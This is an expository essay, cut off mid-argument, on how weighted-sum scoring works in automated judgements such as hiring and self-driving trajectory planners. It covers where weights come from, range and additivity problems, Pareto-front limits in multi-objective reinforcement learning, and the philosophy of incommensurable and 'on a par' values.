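# Weighted criteria in automated evaluative judgement and the problem of incommensurable values

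## How a machine judges by weighted criteria

Weighted scoring is a method for choosing among options by several criteria. Someone lists the criteria, scores every option on each, decides how much each criterion counts, and adds up the weighted scores. A teacher who counts the exam for 60 per cent of the final mark and the coursework for 40 per cent is using this method. Software uses it to score job applicants, the paths a car might take through traffic, and patients waiting for a donated organ. The option with the best total is judged the best, the fairest or the most deserving.

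### Predictions and evaluative judgements

Deciding which of two job applicants is the better hire requires an evaluative judgement, a judgement of how good, fair or deserving something is. Later events don't settle such a judgement in the way they settle a prediction. If an employer estimates the probability that an applicant will still be with the firm in two years, the employer can check that estimate against what happened, at least over many applicants. But if the firm hires someone who rescues its largest project and then leaves after a year, everyone may agree on those facts and still disagree about whether she was the better hire.

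Predicting an event is easily confused with judging merit. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, lists in a single sentence algorithms that help judges determine the risk of reoffending, which is an event, and algorithms that identify the applicant most suited to a vacant post, which is a matter of merit. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski later draws a similar distinction between asking which stock will bring the best return and asking which career is best for a particular person.

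*Human in the Loop!* (Chang, 2024) describes how organisations mostly use such software today. A machine finds that certain features correlate with being a successful employee, or that people in a certain postal code are more likely to default on a loan, and the employer or loan officer decides what to do. Chang contrasts this with machines that make the choice themselves, which she thinks banks and social media companies already have.

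When a machine makes the choice, it has to turn a prediction into a verdict, usually by treating the prediction as one criterion in the evaluation. Suppose a model gives an applicant an 80 per cent chance of staying two years. The employer counts staying as a merit, converts the 80 per cent into 8 points out of 10, and gives that score a weight of one fifth in the total. The prediction now contributes 1.6 points to a judgement of merit. Even if the prediction is perfectly accurate, the employer would still need a different kind of argument to justify the weight of one fifth.

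Evaluation can also enter earlier. Before anyone can correlate features with success, someone must decide whether a successful employee is one who sells a lot, pleases her manager or stays for years, and they can't find the answer in a personnel file.

### The weighted sum

A *criterion* is one respect in which someone judges the options, such as productivity. A *score* is the number an option receives on a criterion. A *weight* is the number by which the system multiplies a criterion's score before adding the scores together, and the *weighted sum* is the total that results:

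S = w1·s1 + w2·s2 + ... + wn·sn

Here s1 to sn are one option's scores on the n criteria, and w1 to wn are the weights, which stay the same for every option. The system calculates S for each option and ranks the options by it. Engineers often add up penalties instead of merits, in which case the lowest total ranks first, but the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

Take a firm that judges applicants on productivity and teamwork, each from 0 to 10. Ana scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork. Ben scores 5 and 8. Assume that the scores are accurate and that nobody disputes them. With a weight of 0.6 on productivity and 0.4 on teamwork, Ana's total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0, and Ben's is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. Other weights give other winners:

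| Weight on productivity | Weight on teamwork | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.8 |

Ana's and Ben's scores on each criterion are the same in every row. If w is the weight on productivity and 1 − w the weight on teamwork, Ana's total is 4 + 5w and Ben's is 8 − 3w, so her lead over him is 8w − 4. Ana ranks higher when w is above 0.5, and Ben ranks higher when it is below. Two managers could therefore agree on every fact about both applicants and still get opposite verdicts from the same software because they chose different weights. Equal weights are not neutral either, since someone has to choose 0.5 just as they would have to choose 0.6.

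The weights don't always matter this much. If Carla applied with 9 for productivity and 8 for teamwork, she would beat both of the others under any positive weights, because she matches or exceeds each of them on both criteria. The weights decide the result only when one option leads on one criterion and trails on another, and unfortunately those are the comparisons people most want help with.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change the ranking, so weights of 3 and 2 favour Ana just as 0.6 and 0.4 do. *What is the Best Way to Optimally Parameterize the MPC Cost Function* (2022), a study of a vehicle controller with eleven weights, fixes one of them because only their relative sizes matter.

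### The trajectory planner of a self-driving car

The hiring example is a toy, but engineers use the method every day. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), a philosophical paper on software that pursues several objectives, takes one of its two main cases from self-driving cars. A car's trajectory planner is the software that works out its path and speed for the next stretch of road. At every time step, the planner compares candidate trajectories using a cost function, which adds weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy efficiency. The car follows the candidate with the lowest total.

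*Tuning and Costs Analysis for a Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Said, Talj and colleagues, 2022) gives in full a weighted function that combines five costs to compare candidate paths. Three of the costs increase as the path curves more sharply, departs from the path chosen a moment earlier, or strays from the centre of the lane. The other two concern safety and depend on the distance to the first obstacle ahead and the room on either side. Since these quantities come in different units, the software first rescales each cost so that the candidate with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. It then multiplies each rescaled cost by its weight and adds the results.

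A prediction turns into part of an evaluation here too. In the planner of Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, the risk term begins as an estimated probability of collision. The software multiplies that probability by a weight and adds it to the costs of driving too slowly, steering too hard and so on. (Above a set level of risk, a very large fixed penalty comes in as well, and nobody can tune that one away.)

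Their system is unusual because the passenger can change its weights by talking. A language model turns a remark into whole numbers from 1 to 10, which scale nominal weights that the researchers tuned by hand. "I'm feeling dizzy" produced a 7 for gentle acceleration and a 5 for keeping up to the target speed. "We are very late, please be quick" produced a 2 for gentle acceleration and a 9 for keeping up to the target speed. Both remarks produced a 5 for collision risk.

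The researchers also simulated a car that had to yield to another vehicle on a ramp and then merge. The road and the list of cost terms were the same in both runs, but the weights differed. With weights that the language model derived from an instruction to put safety before progress, the car kept its distance but was slow to regain speed afterwards. With weights derived from a description of a clear road and a completed merge, it crashed. That description was false when the car had to yield, so the crash is not very surprising, and the researchers conclude that the weights should change as the manoeuvre proceeds.

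Wang calls this use of a single total "pragmatic, not normative". The engineers want a car that drives acceptably, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical view of how risk should fall on different people. That seems a fair description of the practice, but the weights still have ethical consequences. Whatever its designers intended, a planner with a slightly heavier weight on progress may leave a cyclist slightly less room, thousands of times a day.

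### Where the weights come from

People set a system's weights by hand, adjust them until sample outputs look right, or have software learn them from people's choices.

The simplest way to set weights is by hand. A manager, for example, gives productivity a weight of 0.6 because the post involves working alone. NAVSIM, a benchmark that rates planned driving, also uses hand-set weights. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that its original score gives a weight of 5 to time-to-collision, 5 to progress and 2 to comfort, and divides the weighted sum by 12. It then multiplies the result by two further terms, which fall to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. *Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that the added terms allow a compromise between comfort and progress, for example, while a zero in any multiplied term makes the whole score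 zero. The designers therefore decided both which things the car may trade against each other and at what weights. The main advantage of setting weights by hand is that both decisions are open to inspection, although the formula does not show why the designers chose 5 and 2 over 4 and 3.

Weights can be adjusted according to the outputs they produce. Said and colleagues drew 50 random combinations of their five weights and ran each through simulated road scenarios. In the hardest scenario, 92 per cent of the combinations got the car to the end. The four that failed, at a tight passage, all had a low weight on lateral safety and a high one on staying near the lane centre. The researchers narrowed the ranges and repeated the tests until every combination finished smoothly. The final ranges are fairly loose: 5 to 10 per cent each for smoothness and consistency, 5 to 15 per cent for lane tracking,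 and 15 to 65 per cent for each of the two safety terms. The tests ruled out bad weights but did not identify a best set, and the researchers judged what counted as acceptable driving.

Gu, Dolan and Lee (2014) wrote in *On-Road Trajectory Planning for General Autonomous Driving with Enhanced Tunability* that the main drawback of an earlier planner was the need to tune "multiple incommensurable cost terms", meaning terms that lack a common unit of measurement. Weights tuned on one traffic situation also tended to suit only that situation. They split the planning into smaller steps and, where possible, replaced weights with quantities that have a physical meaning, such as a maximum sideways acceleration.

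Adjustment can go wrong even when everyone knows what the right output is. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied reward functions, the formulas that give a learning system points for what it does. Of 24 expert practitioners they surveyed, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. In a separate study, they gave 30 experts a simple grid game with an explicit measure of success, and 53 per cent wrote reward functions whose best strategy was not the one they intended. These experts were rewarding situations rather than weighting criteria, so the figure applies only loosely to weighted sums. But the game had a known goal that could reveal the mistake, which a firm choosing between Ana and Ben does not have.

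The remaining option is to learn the weights from choices people have made. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, used this approach at Baidu because expert tuning was becoming intractable. Judging a single set of parameters could take thousands of driving scenarios. They recorded a human driver, generated random alternative trajectories for the same situations, and trained the scoring function to rank the human's trajectory above the alternatives. This assumes that human driving is, on average, close to the best possible.

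*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) fits the weights of a plain weighted sum. If C(i) is the weighted cost of candidate motion i, the model gives the probability that a driver picks it as

P(i) = exp(−C(i)) / [exp(−C(1)) + ... + exp(−C(m))]

where m is the number of candidates. Cheap motions are likely choices and expensive ones unlikely. The software then looks for the weights that make the drivers' actual choices most probable, with a small penalty on large weights. In this model the overall size of the weights does matter, because larger weights describe a driver who departs less often from the cheapest option.

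More than one set of weights can fit the same choices. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) names this ambiguity as the main problem with an influential early method from 2004, and later methods reduce it. In the hiring example, suppose the firm once preferred an applicant with scores of 8 and 5 to one with 6 and 6. A weighted sum gives this result only if the weight on productivity is above one third. Suppose the firm also preferred someone with 4 and 9 to someone with 8 and 3, which requires a weight below 0.6. Every weight between one third and 0.6 fits both choices, but a weight of 0.4 gives the next job to Ben, while 0.55 gives it to Ana.

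More records would narrow that gap if the managers behind them had a definite weight in mind and applied it consistently. They may have, and there may even be a correct weight for teamwork at this firm that better data and more careful managers would gradually approach. Wang doubts that this holds in general, because moral philosophy often gives no reason to regard any single set of precise weights for values such as efficiency and fairness as correct. (A pure utilitarian, who recognises only one ultimate value, may escape the problem.) Chang holds that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good. Kozlovski holds that a company settles whether it stands for teamwork or individual efficiency by committing itself, since there is no right answer beforehand. The software will still print 7.0 for Ana and 6.2 for Ben, which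 leaves open whether there is a right set of weights to find and, if there isn't, what the machine's verdict is worth.

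## What a weight means and what adding up assumes

A firm that sets weights commits itself to an exchange rate between criteria, whether or not anyone there thinks of it that way. With weights of 0.6 on productivity and 0.4 on teamwork, an applicant who loses one point of productivity needs 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 more points of teamwork to keep the same total. In general, w1/w2 units of the second criterion make up for one lost unit of the first. Decision analysts, who advise organisations on choices with several objectives, usually call this a value trade-off. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines the term as how much more of one objective it takes to make up for achieving less of another.

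An exchange rate depends on its units. If the firm starts marking productivity out of 100 but keeps marking teamwork out of 10, Ana's 9 for productivity becomes a 90. The weight on productivity then has to fall from 0.6 to 0.06 to keep the ranking the same, even though productivity is just as important as before.

A manager who says that "teamwork matters 45 per cent" has said little until she specifies how large a difference in teamwork she is comparing with how large a difference in productivity. The difference in teamwork could be between the best and worst imaginable, or only between the best and worst in this pool of applicants.

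### How a losing applicant can change the winner

Software often rescales each criterion to fit the range of options at hand. The trajectory planner of Said and colleagues, for example, assigns 0 to the lowest cost among the candidate paths and 1 to the highest. Suppose the firm similarly rescales its applicants' scores, so that on each criterion the lowest score in the pool becomes 0, the highest becomes 1, and the rest fall proportionally in between. The manager sets the weights at 0.55 for productivity and 0.45 for teamwork.

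Suppose only Ana and Ben apply. Ana scores 9 for productivity and 4 for teamwork, and Ben scores 5 and 8. Each is best on one criterion and worst on the other, and Ana wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Then Dee applies, with 1 for productivity and 8 for teamwork. Ben equals her on teamwork and scores four points higher on productivity, so nobody would hire her while he is available.

| Applicant | Original scores | Rescaled without Dee | Total | Rescaled with Dee | Total |
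|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9, 4 | 1, 0 | 0.55 | 1, 0 | 0.55 |
| Ben | 5, 8 | 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.5, 1 | 0.725 |
| Dee | 1, 8 | – | – | 0, 1 | 0.45 |

Ben now beats Ana by 0.725 to 0.55, although neither of them has changed and the weights are the same. Dee's low score has stretched the productivity scale from four points to eight, so each point of productivity counts for half as much as before. One point of productivity was worth about 1.22 points of teamwork without her, and is worth about 0.61 with her. The manager never decided to halve this exchange rate, and she may not notice the change. In a planner that rescales its costs, a candidate path too poor to be chosen could in principle change which of the better paths the car follows.

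### Swing weights and fixed scales

Decision analysts have a standard remedy, swing weighting, which the British government's guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* explains. The analysts find the worst and the best option on each criterion. They ask the decision-makers which swing from worst to best matters most, and give that criterion a weight of 100. They weight the other criteria relative to that one, so a criterion whose swing matters half as much gets 50.

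According to the guidance, weights must not be based on importance alone. Safety is important in a family car, but if all the cars being compared are about equally safe, it should get a low weight because it does little to distinguish them.

With only Ana and Ben in the pool, the manager would compare raising someone's productivity from 5 to 9 with raising someone's teamwork from 4 to 8. If she rates the first swing 100 and the second 82, dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.55 and 0.45. When Dee applies, the productivity swing runs from 1 to 9, which is twice as wide. If a point on either scale is worth as much to the manager as before, she should now rate the teamwork swing 41 to productivity's 100, and the weights become about 0.71 and 0.29. Ana still beats Ben, by 0.71 to 0.645, so Dee no longer affects who wins.

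People adjust their weights too little when the range changes. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results from eight studies, some of which use an index that is 0 for no adjustment and 1 for full adjustment. Two of the studies averaged 0.34. In two experiments reported in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer found that the adjustment depends heavily on how analysts ask for the weights. Monat gives Fischer's index as 0.12 when people simply stated how important each criterion was, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people made explicit trade-offs.

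To make an explicit trade-off, the manager describes two applicants she would find equally good. If she thinks someone with 5 for productivity and 8.9 for teamwork would be exactly as good as Ana, then four points of productivity are worth 4.9 points of teamwork, an exchange rate of about 1.22. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) refers readers who want to set weights properly to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a 1976 textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa that works through comparisons of this sort.

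In Monat's example of what can happen otherwise, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. When the buyer rescales each criterion to run from 0 to 10 across the three cars, the Cavalier wins with 7.0 points, ahead of the Saturn with 4.1 and the Accord with 3.0. (The article prints 0.3 for the Accord, evidently a slip.) The buyer saves $200 over the Accord but gets a car that is clearly worse on everything except price. A partial correction isn't enough here, because even with the weights Monat calculates for an index of 0.62, the Cavalier beats the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94.

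His own remedy is to fix the ends of each scale without looking at the options. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) distinguishes such global scales from local ones, whose ends depend on the options. The original marks out of 10 use a global scale, so Ana beats Ben by 6.75 to 6.35 whether or not Dee applies. But somebody still has to decide what earns a 0 or a 10. Monat would combine global scales with plain statements of importance, which seems sensible only if people had those same end points in mind when they said how important each criterion was.

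### Criteria that depend on one another

Assume now that the firm has fixed its scales and knows exactly what its weights mean. A plain weighted sum then applies the same exchange rate everywhere. That is a strong assumption, and decision analysts often relax it by giving each criterion its own curve:

v(x1, ..., xn) = w1·v1(x1) + ... + wn·vn(xn)

Here x1 is an applicant's level on the first criterion, and the curve v1 converts that level into value. A curve can flatten, so that an improvement in teamwork from 4 to 6 adds more value than one from 8 to 10. The plain weighted sum is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

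Even with curves, adding up requires that the trade-off between some criteria should not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the firm scores honesty as well. Among honest applicants it prefers Ben's profile to Ana's, because it values people who work well with others. Among dishonest ones it prefers Ana's profile, because a swindler whom everyone likes and trusts can do more damage than one who keeps to himself. Both preferences seem reasonable, but no additive score can represent the two together. If two applicants are equally honest, the honesty term adds the same amount to both totals and drops out of the comparison, which leaves

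Ana's lead = w1·[v1(9) − v1(5)] − w2·[v2(8) − v2(4)]

Honesty no longer appears. Whatever the weights and curves, the same profile leads at every level of honesty.

Smith and Dyer state the general condition, for which they cite Gérard Debreu as well as Keeney and Raiffa. With three or more criteria, an additive value function exists if and only if the criteria are *mutually preferentially independent*. This means that for any group of criteria, people's preferences among levels of those criteria stay the same whatever the levels of the remaining ones. (With only two criteria, additivity needs a further condition about how trade-offs at different levels match up.)

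The condition is about what people value, not about how the criteria go together in the world. Even if every applicant the firm has seen who scored higher on productivity also scored higher on teamwork, the firm could still trade one for the other at a constant rate. Under the British guidance, criteria should have no causal links between them, which is a different requirement.

Analysts can also arrive at a wrong formula even when the condition holds. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a future life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a factor for consumption. These preferences have an additive form because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. But an analyst who asks about each criterion separately will learn that a quality of 0.6 is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1, and that the value of a life's length is proportional to the square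 root of the years. It is then natural to add these values rather than their logarithms.

A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose we leave out consumption, rescale the other two criteria over the ranges in the example (a quality of 0.2 to 1 and a length of 0 to 50 years), and weight them equally. Zero years in perfect health then score 0.5, while ten years at a quality of 0.4 score 0.225, so the formula ranks not living at all above living for ten years. The person would have said that zero years are worth nothing, because good health is worth more to someone who has longer to enjoy it, but the analyst's questions didn't bring this out.

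More careful questions would avoid the error. Smith and Dyer think almost no analyst asks them, because people find them so hard to answer. They discuss a study for the US Air Force that added up 134 criteria to compare 43 ideas for future systems. Its analysts wrote only that they had used standard techniques.

### Whether moral considerations add up

Morton and Fasolo write in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA* that an additive form "disallows interactions in value between criteria". Moral philosophers have long argued about such interactions.

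One famous dispute concerns two cases that James Rachels described in 1975. Two men each set out to drown a cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Neither man seems to have behaved worse, although one killed and the other only let someone die. Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally in euthanasia either.

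Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this style of argument covertly assumes additivity, as Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*. If killing always added the same amount of badness, then one pair of cases in which it added none would show that it never adds any. But the amount may depend on other features of the case, and if it does, we can infer little from the drowned cousins about patients who ask to die.

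Brown takes another example from Graham Oddie that goes back to Kant. On Kant's view, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. We cannot represent both judgements by adding one number for a person's character to another for their happiness, because the first judgement requires happiness to add more than unhappiness does, and the second requires it to add less.

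Brown himself thinks that additivity survives the example. The example defeats only the naive rule that the value of X and Y together is the value of X plus the value of Y. This rule counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Applied to X and X, it implies that X has twice its own value, which is possible only if everything has zero value. Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of X only the value of the part of Y that does not overlap with X, which is the proposition "if X, then Y". Kant's view is additive under this rule, because "if virtuous, then happy" can have a high value however bad it is for the vicious to be happy.

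This is a good defence of additivity as a thesis about the value of propositions, but a weaker defence of additive scoring systems. If an assessment form has one line for character and one for happiness, its total can't reflect Kant's view unless somebody adds a line for "if virtuous, then happy".

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons is a more radical challenge. It holds that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one situation may count for nothing in another, or even against it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, cite him for the case of lying, which is normally bad but can be good in a game of Contraband, where bluffing is part of the play. If a designer gives lying a negative weight, it counts against an act in the game as it does everywhere else.

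Laitinen and Sahlgren describe several cases, including lying in games, in which differences in value do not match differences in plain description. A tenth car adds much less to its owner's life than the first did. A machine with one part missing may be worthless as a machine, although every remaining part is as good as before. Some values have thresholds. Every adult above a certain level of competence has the full right to run their own life, and becoming more capable does not increase that right. Other values depend on the kind of thing being judged, much as a big flea is still a small animal.

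They think two situations that are alike in every descriptive respect must also be alike in value. But they argue that the distance between two options in the data is a poor guide to how much better one of them is. A system that compares options by such distances needs evaluative input from people, and would need it even if all values shared a common unit.

### What interaction terms can repair

An engineer may reply that nobody has to use such a simple formula. With p for productivity and t for teamwork, one can add a term for the two together:

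S = w1·p + w2·t + w3·p·t

A point of productivity is now worth w1 + w3·t, so the exchange rate changes with the level of teamwork. An interaction term can also represent Kant's view. Let G be 1 for a virtuous person and −1 for a vicious one, let H be 1 for happy and −1 for unhappy, and score each combination as 2G + GH. The happy virtuous person gets 3, the unhappy virtuous person 1, the unhappy vicious person −1 and the happy vicious person −3, which fits both of Kant's judgements. A large enough neural network can approximate practically any continuous relation between its inputs and a score, without anyone having to specify the interactions.

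This answers Kagan's objection, at least for automated scoring. It also answers most of the examples from Laitinen and Sahlgren, who themselves say that designers could program a robot to allow for diminishing returns. A flattening curve handles the tenth car, a step handles the threshold, and an extra input for the kind of animal handles the flea and the elephant.

Dancy is harder to satisfy. A term that combines lying with playing a game works only if the system has an input for whether people are playing a game. Dancy is sceptical about moral principles in general, and he would presumably doubt that anyone can list all such inputs in advance. A network that learns from many human judgements may pick up inputs that no designer would have thought of, but only if its data reflect them.

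For the Air Force's 134 criteria, the repair would need 8,911 extra terms for the pairs alone, and somebody would have to justify the weight of each. A neural network spares the analysts that work, but a manager can no longer look up what a point of teamwork is worth and dispute it. Both methods still give each option a single number. As Wang notes, this presupposes completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

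### Options that no weights select

A plain weighted sum has another limit, even if the criteria don't interact. Suppose Cal applies instead of Dee, with 6.5 for productivity and 6 for teamwork. Cal is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other applicant is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. He beats Ana on teamwork and Ben on productivity. On the original scales, with w as the weight on productivity, his total is 6 + 0.5w, against 4 + 5w for Ana and 8 − 3w for Ben. Cal beats Ana only if w is below 0.444, and he beats Ben only if w is above 0.571. No weight meets both conditions, so Cal never gets the job, whatever the firm thinks about the relative importance of the two criteria. But a manager who worries about weak points and judges each applicant by the lower of the two scores would choose Cal, giving him a 6, Ben a 5 and Ana a 4.

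On a graph with productivity on one axis and teamwork on the other, the straight line from Ana to Ben passes through the point with 7 for productivity and 6 for teamwork. Cal falls just short of that line, and a weighted sum can single out only options that lie beyond such lines. If Cal had 7.5 for productivity, he would lie beyond the line and win for any w between 0.444 and 0.571.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning know this limit well. They train software by trial and error to pursue several goals, each with its own reward, and commonly combine the rewards into one number, which is called scalarisation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to do this in the field. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) explains that whether weights can reach every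 Pareto-optimal option depends on the shape of the Pareto front, the set of all such options. Weights can reach them all if the front bulges outwards everywhere, but not if it has a dent like the one where Cal sits.

The dents in the set of achievable results disappear when software may randomise and only averages count. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions) if policies may be random, but may miss some if policies must be deterministic. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also defends linear weights for a standard class of problems in which this set has no dents.

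A firm with hundreds of posts could hire people like Ana for half of them and people like Ben for the other half. Its staff would then average 7 for productivity and 6 for teamwork, at least as good as Cal on both. The weights would still give it no reason to mix, because the mixture gets the top score only at w = 0.5, where hiring only people like Ana or only people like Ben scores just as well. A firm with a single post could toss a coin between Ana and Ben, but it would get one of them, not an employee who scores 7 and 6.

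Non-linear formulas can reach Cal directly. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives the formula for one of them, Chebyshev scalarisation:

g = max |wi·(fi − zi)|

Here fi is an option's score on criterion i, and zi is the score of an ideal option on it. The formula measures each option by its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal on any criterion, and the lowest result wins. If the ideal is the best score in the pool on each criterion, 9 and 8, then with equal weights Ana and Ben both get 2 and Cal gets 1.25, so Cal wins. Cal can also win if the firm applies a curve to the scores before adding them up. With logarithms, for example, Cal wins when the weight on productivity is between about 0.52 and 0.55.

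A system that uses an ideal point needs a way to set it. In the experiments of *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed version of the Chebyshev formula was the most reliable on badly dented fronts, but the learning software had no ideal point to start from and had to keep revising an estimate. In hiring, an ideal point that moves causes the same problem that Dee did. With weights of 0.45 on productivity and 0.55 on teamwork, Cal beats Ana and Ben. If someone with 2 for productivity and 10 for teamwork applies, the ideal for teamwork rises from 8 to 10, and Ben gets the job instead of Cal.

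Non-linear formulas also make learning harder. Reinforcement learning usually relies on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a course of action into the reward now and the value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a non-linear formula breaks the additivity this split depends on. For example, a manager who judges people by the weaker of two yearly totals can't say how good a productive December was until she knows the totals for the other eleven months.

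The practical results are mixed. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), Chebyshev scalarisation did better in one experiment and the weighted sum did better in the other, but both tended to miss many optimal solutions. A method that learns many policies in a single run found almost the whole Pareto-optimal set in the first experiment, though somebody then has to choose one of them. In one task in *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search*, weighted sums with randomly varying weights did about as well as a method that searched for the Pareto front. The dents exist, but a designer can't tell how much they matter without looking at the specific problem.

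### Tuned weights and proxies

All these formulas depend on what designers put into them, which Ruth Chang has also criticised. In a talk at Oxford in February 2025, which Cheng summarises in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she discussed tuning weights on sample outputs. Her main complaint was that this leaves no room for hard choices. A more ordinary worry is that, if trade-offs depend on circumstances, weights tuned on sample cases may not hold in new ones.

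Suppose a firm values applicants by the product of their two scores, though it has never stated this rule. It tunes a weighted sum on past applicants, all of whom scored 7, 8 or 9 on each criterion. Equal weights look excellent because they rank these applicants exactly as the product does, except that they tie an applicant scoring 9 and 7 with one scoring 8 and 8. Then the firm has to choose between an applicant with 9 and 2 and another with 5 and 5. The sample could not have shown the firm that the weighted sum would favour the first by 5.5 to 5 while the product favours the second by 25 to 18.

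Engineers have met this problem in trajectory planning for vehicles. Gu, Dolan and Lee found that weights tuned on one traffic situation tended to suit only that situation. According to Wang, much of the literature on trajectory planning is about how sensitive planners are to tuning and which ranges of weights work across driving conditions. Said and colleagues found ranges that worked in all their test scenarios. Tuned weights can therefore work in situations other than the one they were tuned on, but designers have to test whether they do.

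Chang also criticised the scores in the talk. She argued that designers assume they can reach an evaluative goal by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy for it across a wide range of circumstances. Her example is a firm that wants the best candidate and looks for CVs that closely match those of its present staff. The software may then mark people down only because they differ demographically from those staff. Chang thinks such proxies will necessarily fail in the long run, even if they give impressive results at first. She would prefer small, specialised systems that mostly work with evaluative facts themselves, each built for a distinct kind of normative problem.

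Chang's "necessarily" may be too strong. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are right that situations alike in every descriptive respect are alike in value, some enormously complicated description would track merit in all circumstances. Chang's claim is much more convincing about the proxies that firms can measure. It is also hard to see how a machine could access evaluative facts except through human records, such as a panel's ratings of past applicants, and a panel can be wrong about merit.

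Her complaint does matter for the weights. If Ana's 9 for productivity is really a count of her sales, the manager who gave productivity a weight of 0.55 has set an exchange rate between sales and teamwork. When the firm's market goes from boom to slump, the same sales take far more skill, but the software will still trade them for teamwork at the old rate.

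## Better, worse, equal or on a par

Suppose the firm's scales have fixed ends, its scores are accurate, and its criteria can properly be added together, as a decision analyst would require. The manager still has to decide whether a point of productivity is worth 1.22 points of teamwork, in which case Ana gets the job, or only 0.82, in which case Ben does. Whether there is a right answer depends on why the comparison is hard, and philosophers disagree about why.

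### Lacking a unit and lacking a comparison

Two things are *incommensurable* if no common unit measures them both. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, explains the idea with scales such as metres and degrees Celsius. If there is no such scale for how good a career is, nobody can truthfully say that the intellectual satisfaction of being a philosopher is 1.18 times as great as the financial security of being a lawyer.

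*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) defines two things as *incomparable* if no positive relation holds between them. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "equally good", describes how two things stand to each other, while a negative one, such as "not worse than", only rules something out. The definition leaves open how many positive relations there are.

People also have to compare things in a particular respect. Mozart can be more creative than someone else, or worse at chess, but he can't simply be better. For the firm, the respect is how good a hire someone would be. Chang allows that such a respect may be just a list of the relevant criteria.

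Things without a common unit can still be easy to rank. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to someone's well-being, but the achievement obviously adds more. Chang calls comparisons like this "nominal-notable", because they compare a poor example of one kind of good with an excellent example of another. She points out that Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor, although music and sculpture call for different kinds of creativity.

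These easy comparisons already restrict the weights. Suppose Eve applies, with 1 for productivity and 5 for teamwork, and everyone agrees that Ana, with 9 and 4, would be the better hire. If the weights are w on productivity and 1 − w on teamwork, Ana's lead over Eve is 9w − 1, so anyone who agrees has to reject every value of w of one ninth or less. Some weights are therefore wrong even without a common unit. Whether comparisons could ever narrow w down to a single value remains an open question.

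Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different ways. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used "incommensurable" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". Hájek and Rabinowicz (2022), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, call two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is a claim about ranking and not about units. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, call such pairs "incomparable", so they count Chang as a believer in incomparability, although she insists that many of these pairs are comparable.

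Chang rejects *trichotomy*, the thesis that if two things are comparable, one of them must be better or they must be equally good. Someone can accept trichotomy and still believe that some options are incomparable. An agent might reasonably have neither a preference nor indifference between such options, which completeness rules out. If trichotomy is false, there is a further objection to completeness, because people could reasonably have a fourth attitude towards options they have fully compared.

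### The small improvement argument

Chang's case begins with an argument that Ronald de Sousa introduced in 1974 and Joseph Raz later used to defend incomparability. In the version in *Hard Choices*, a diner chooses between apple pie and lemon sorbet, and all that matters is how they taste to her right now. The sorbet is tart, cool and refreshing. The pie is sweet, warm and comforting. She tries both and judges that neither tastes better. Then she adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, but she still doesn't find it better than the sorbet. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

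1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse to her than the sorbet.
2. The pie with cream tastes better to her than the pie without it.
3. The pie with cream does not taste better to her than the sorbet.
4. Therefore the pie and the sorbet do not taste equally good to her.
5. Therefore the pie is not better than the sorbet, not worse, and not equally good.

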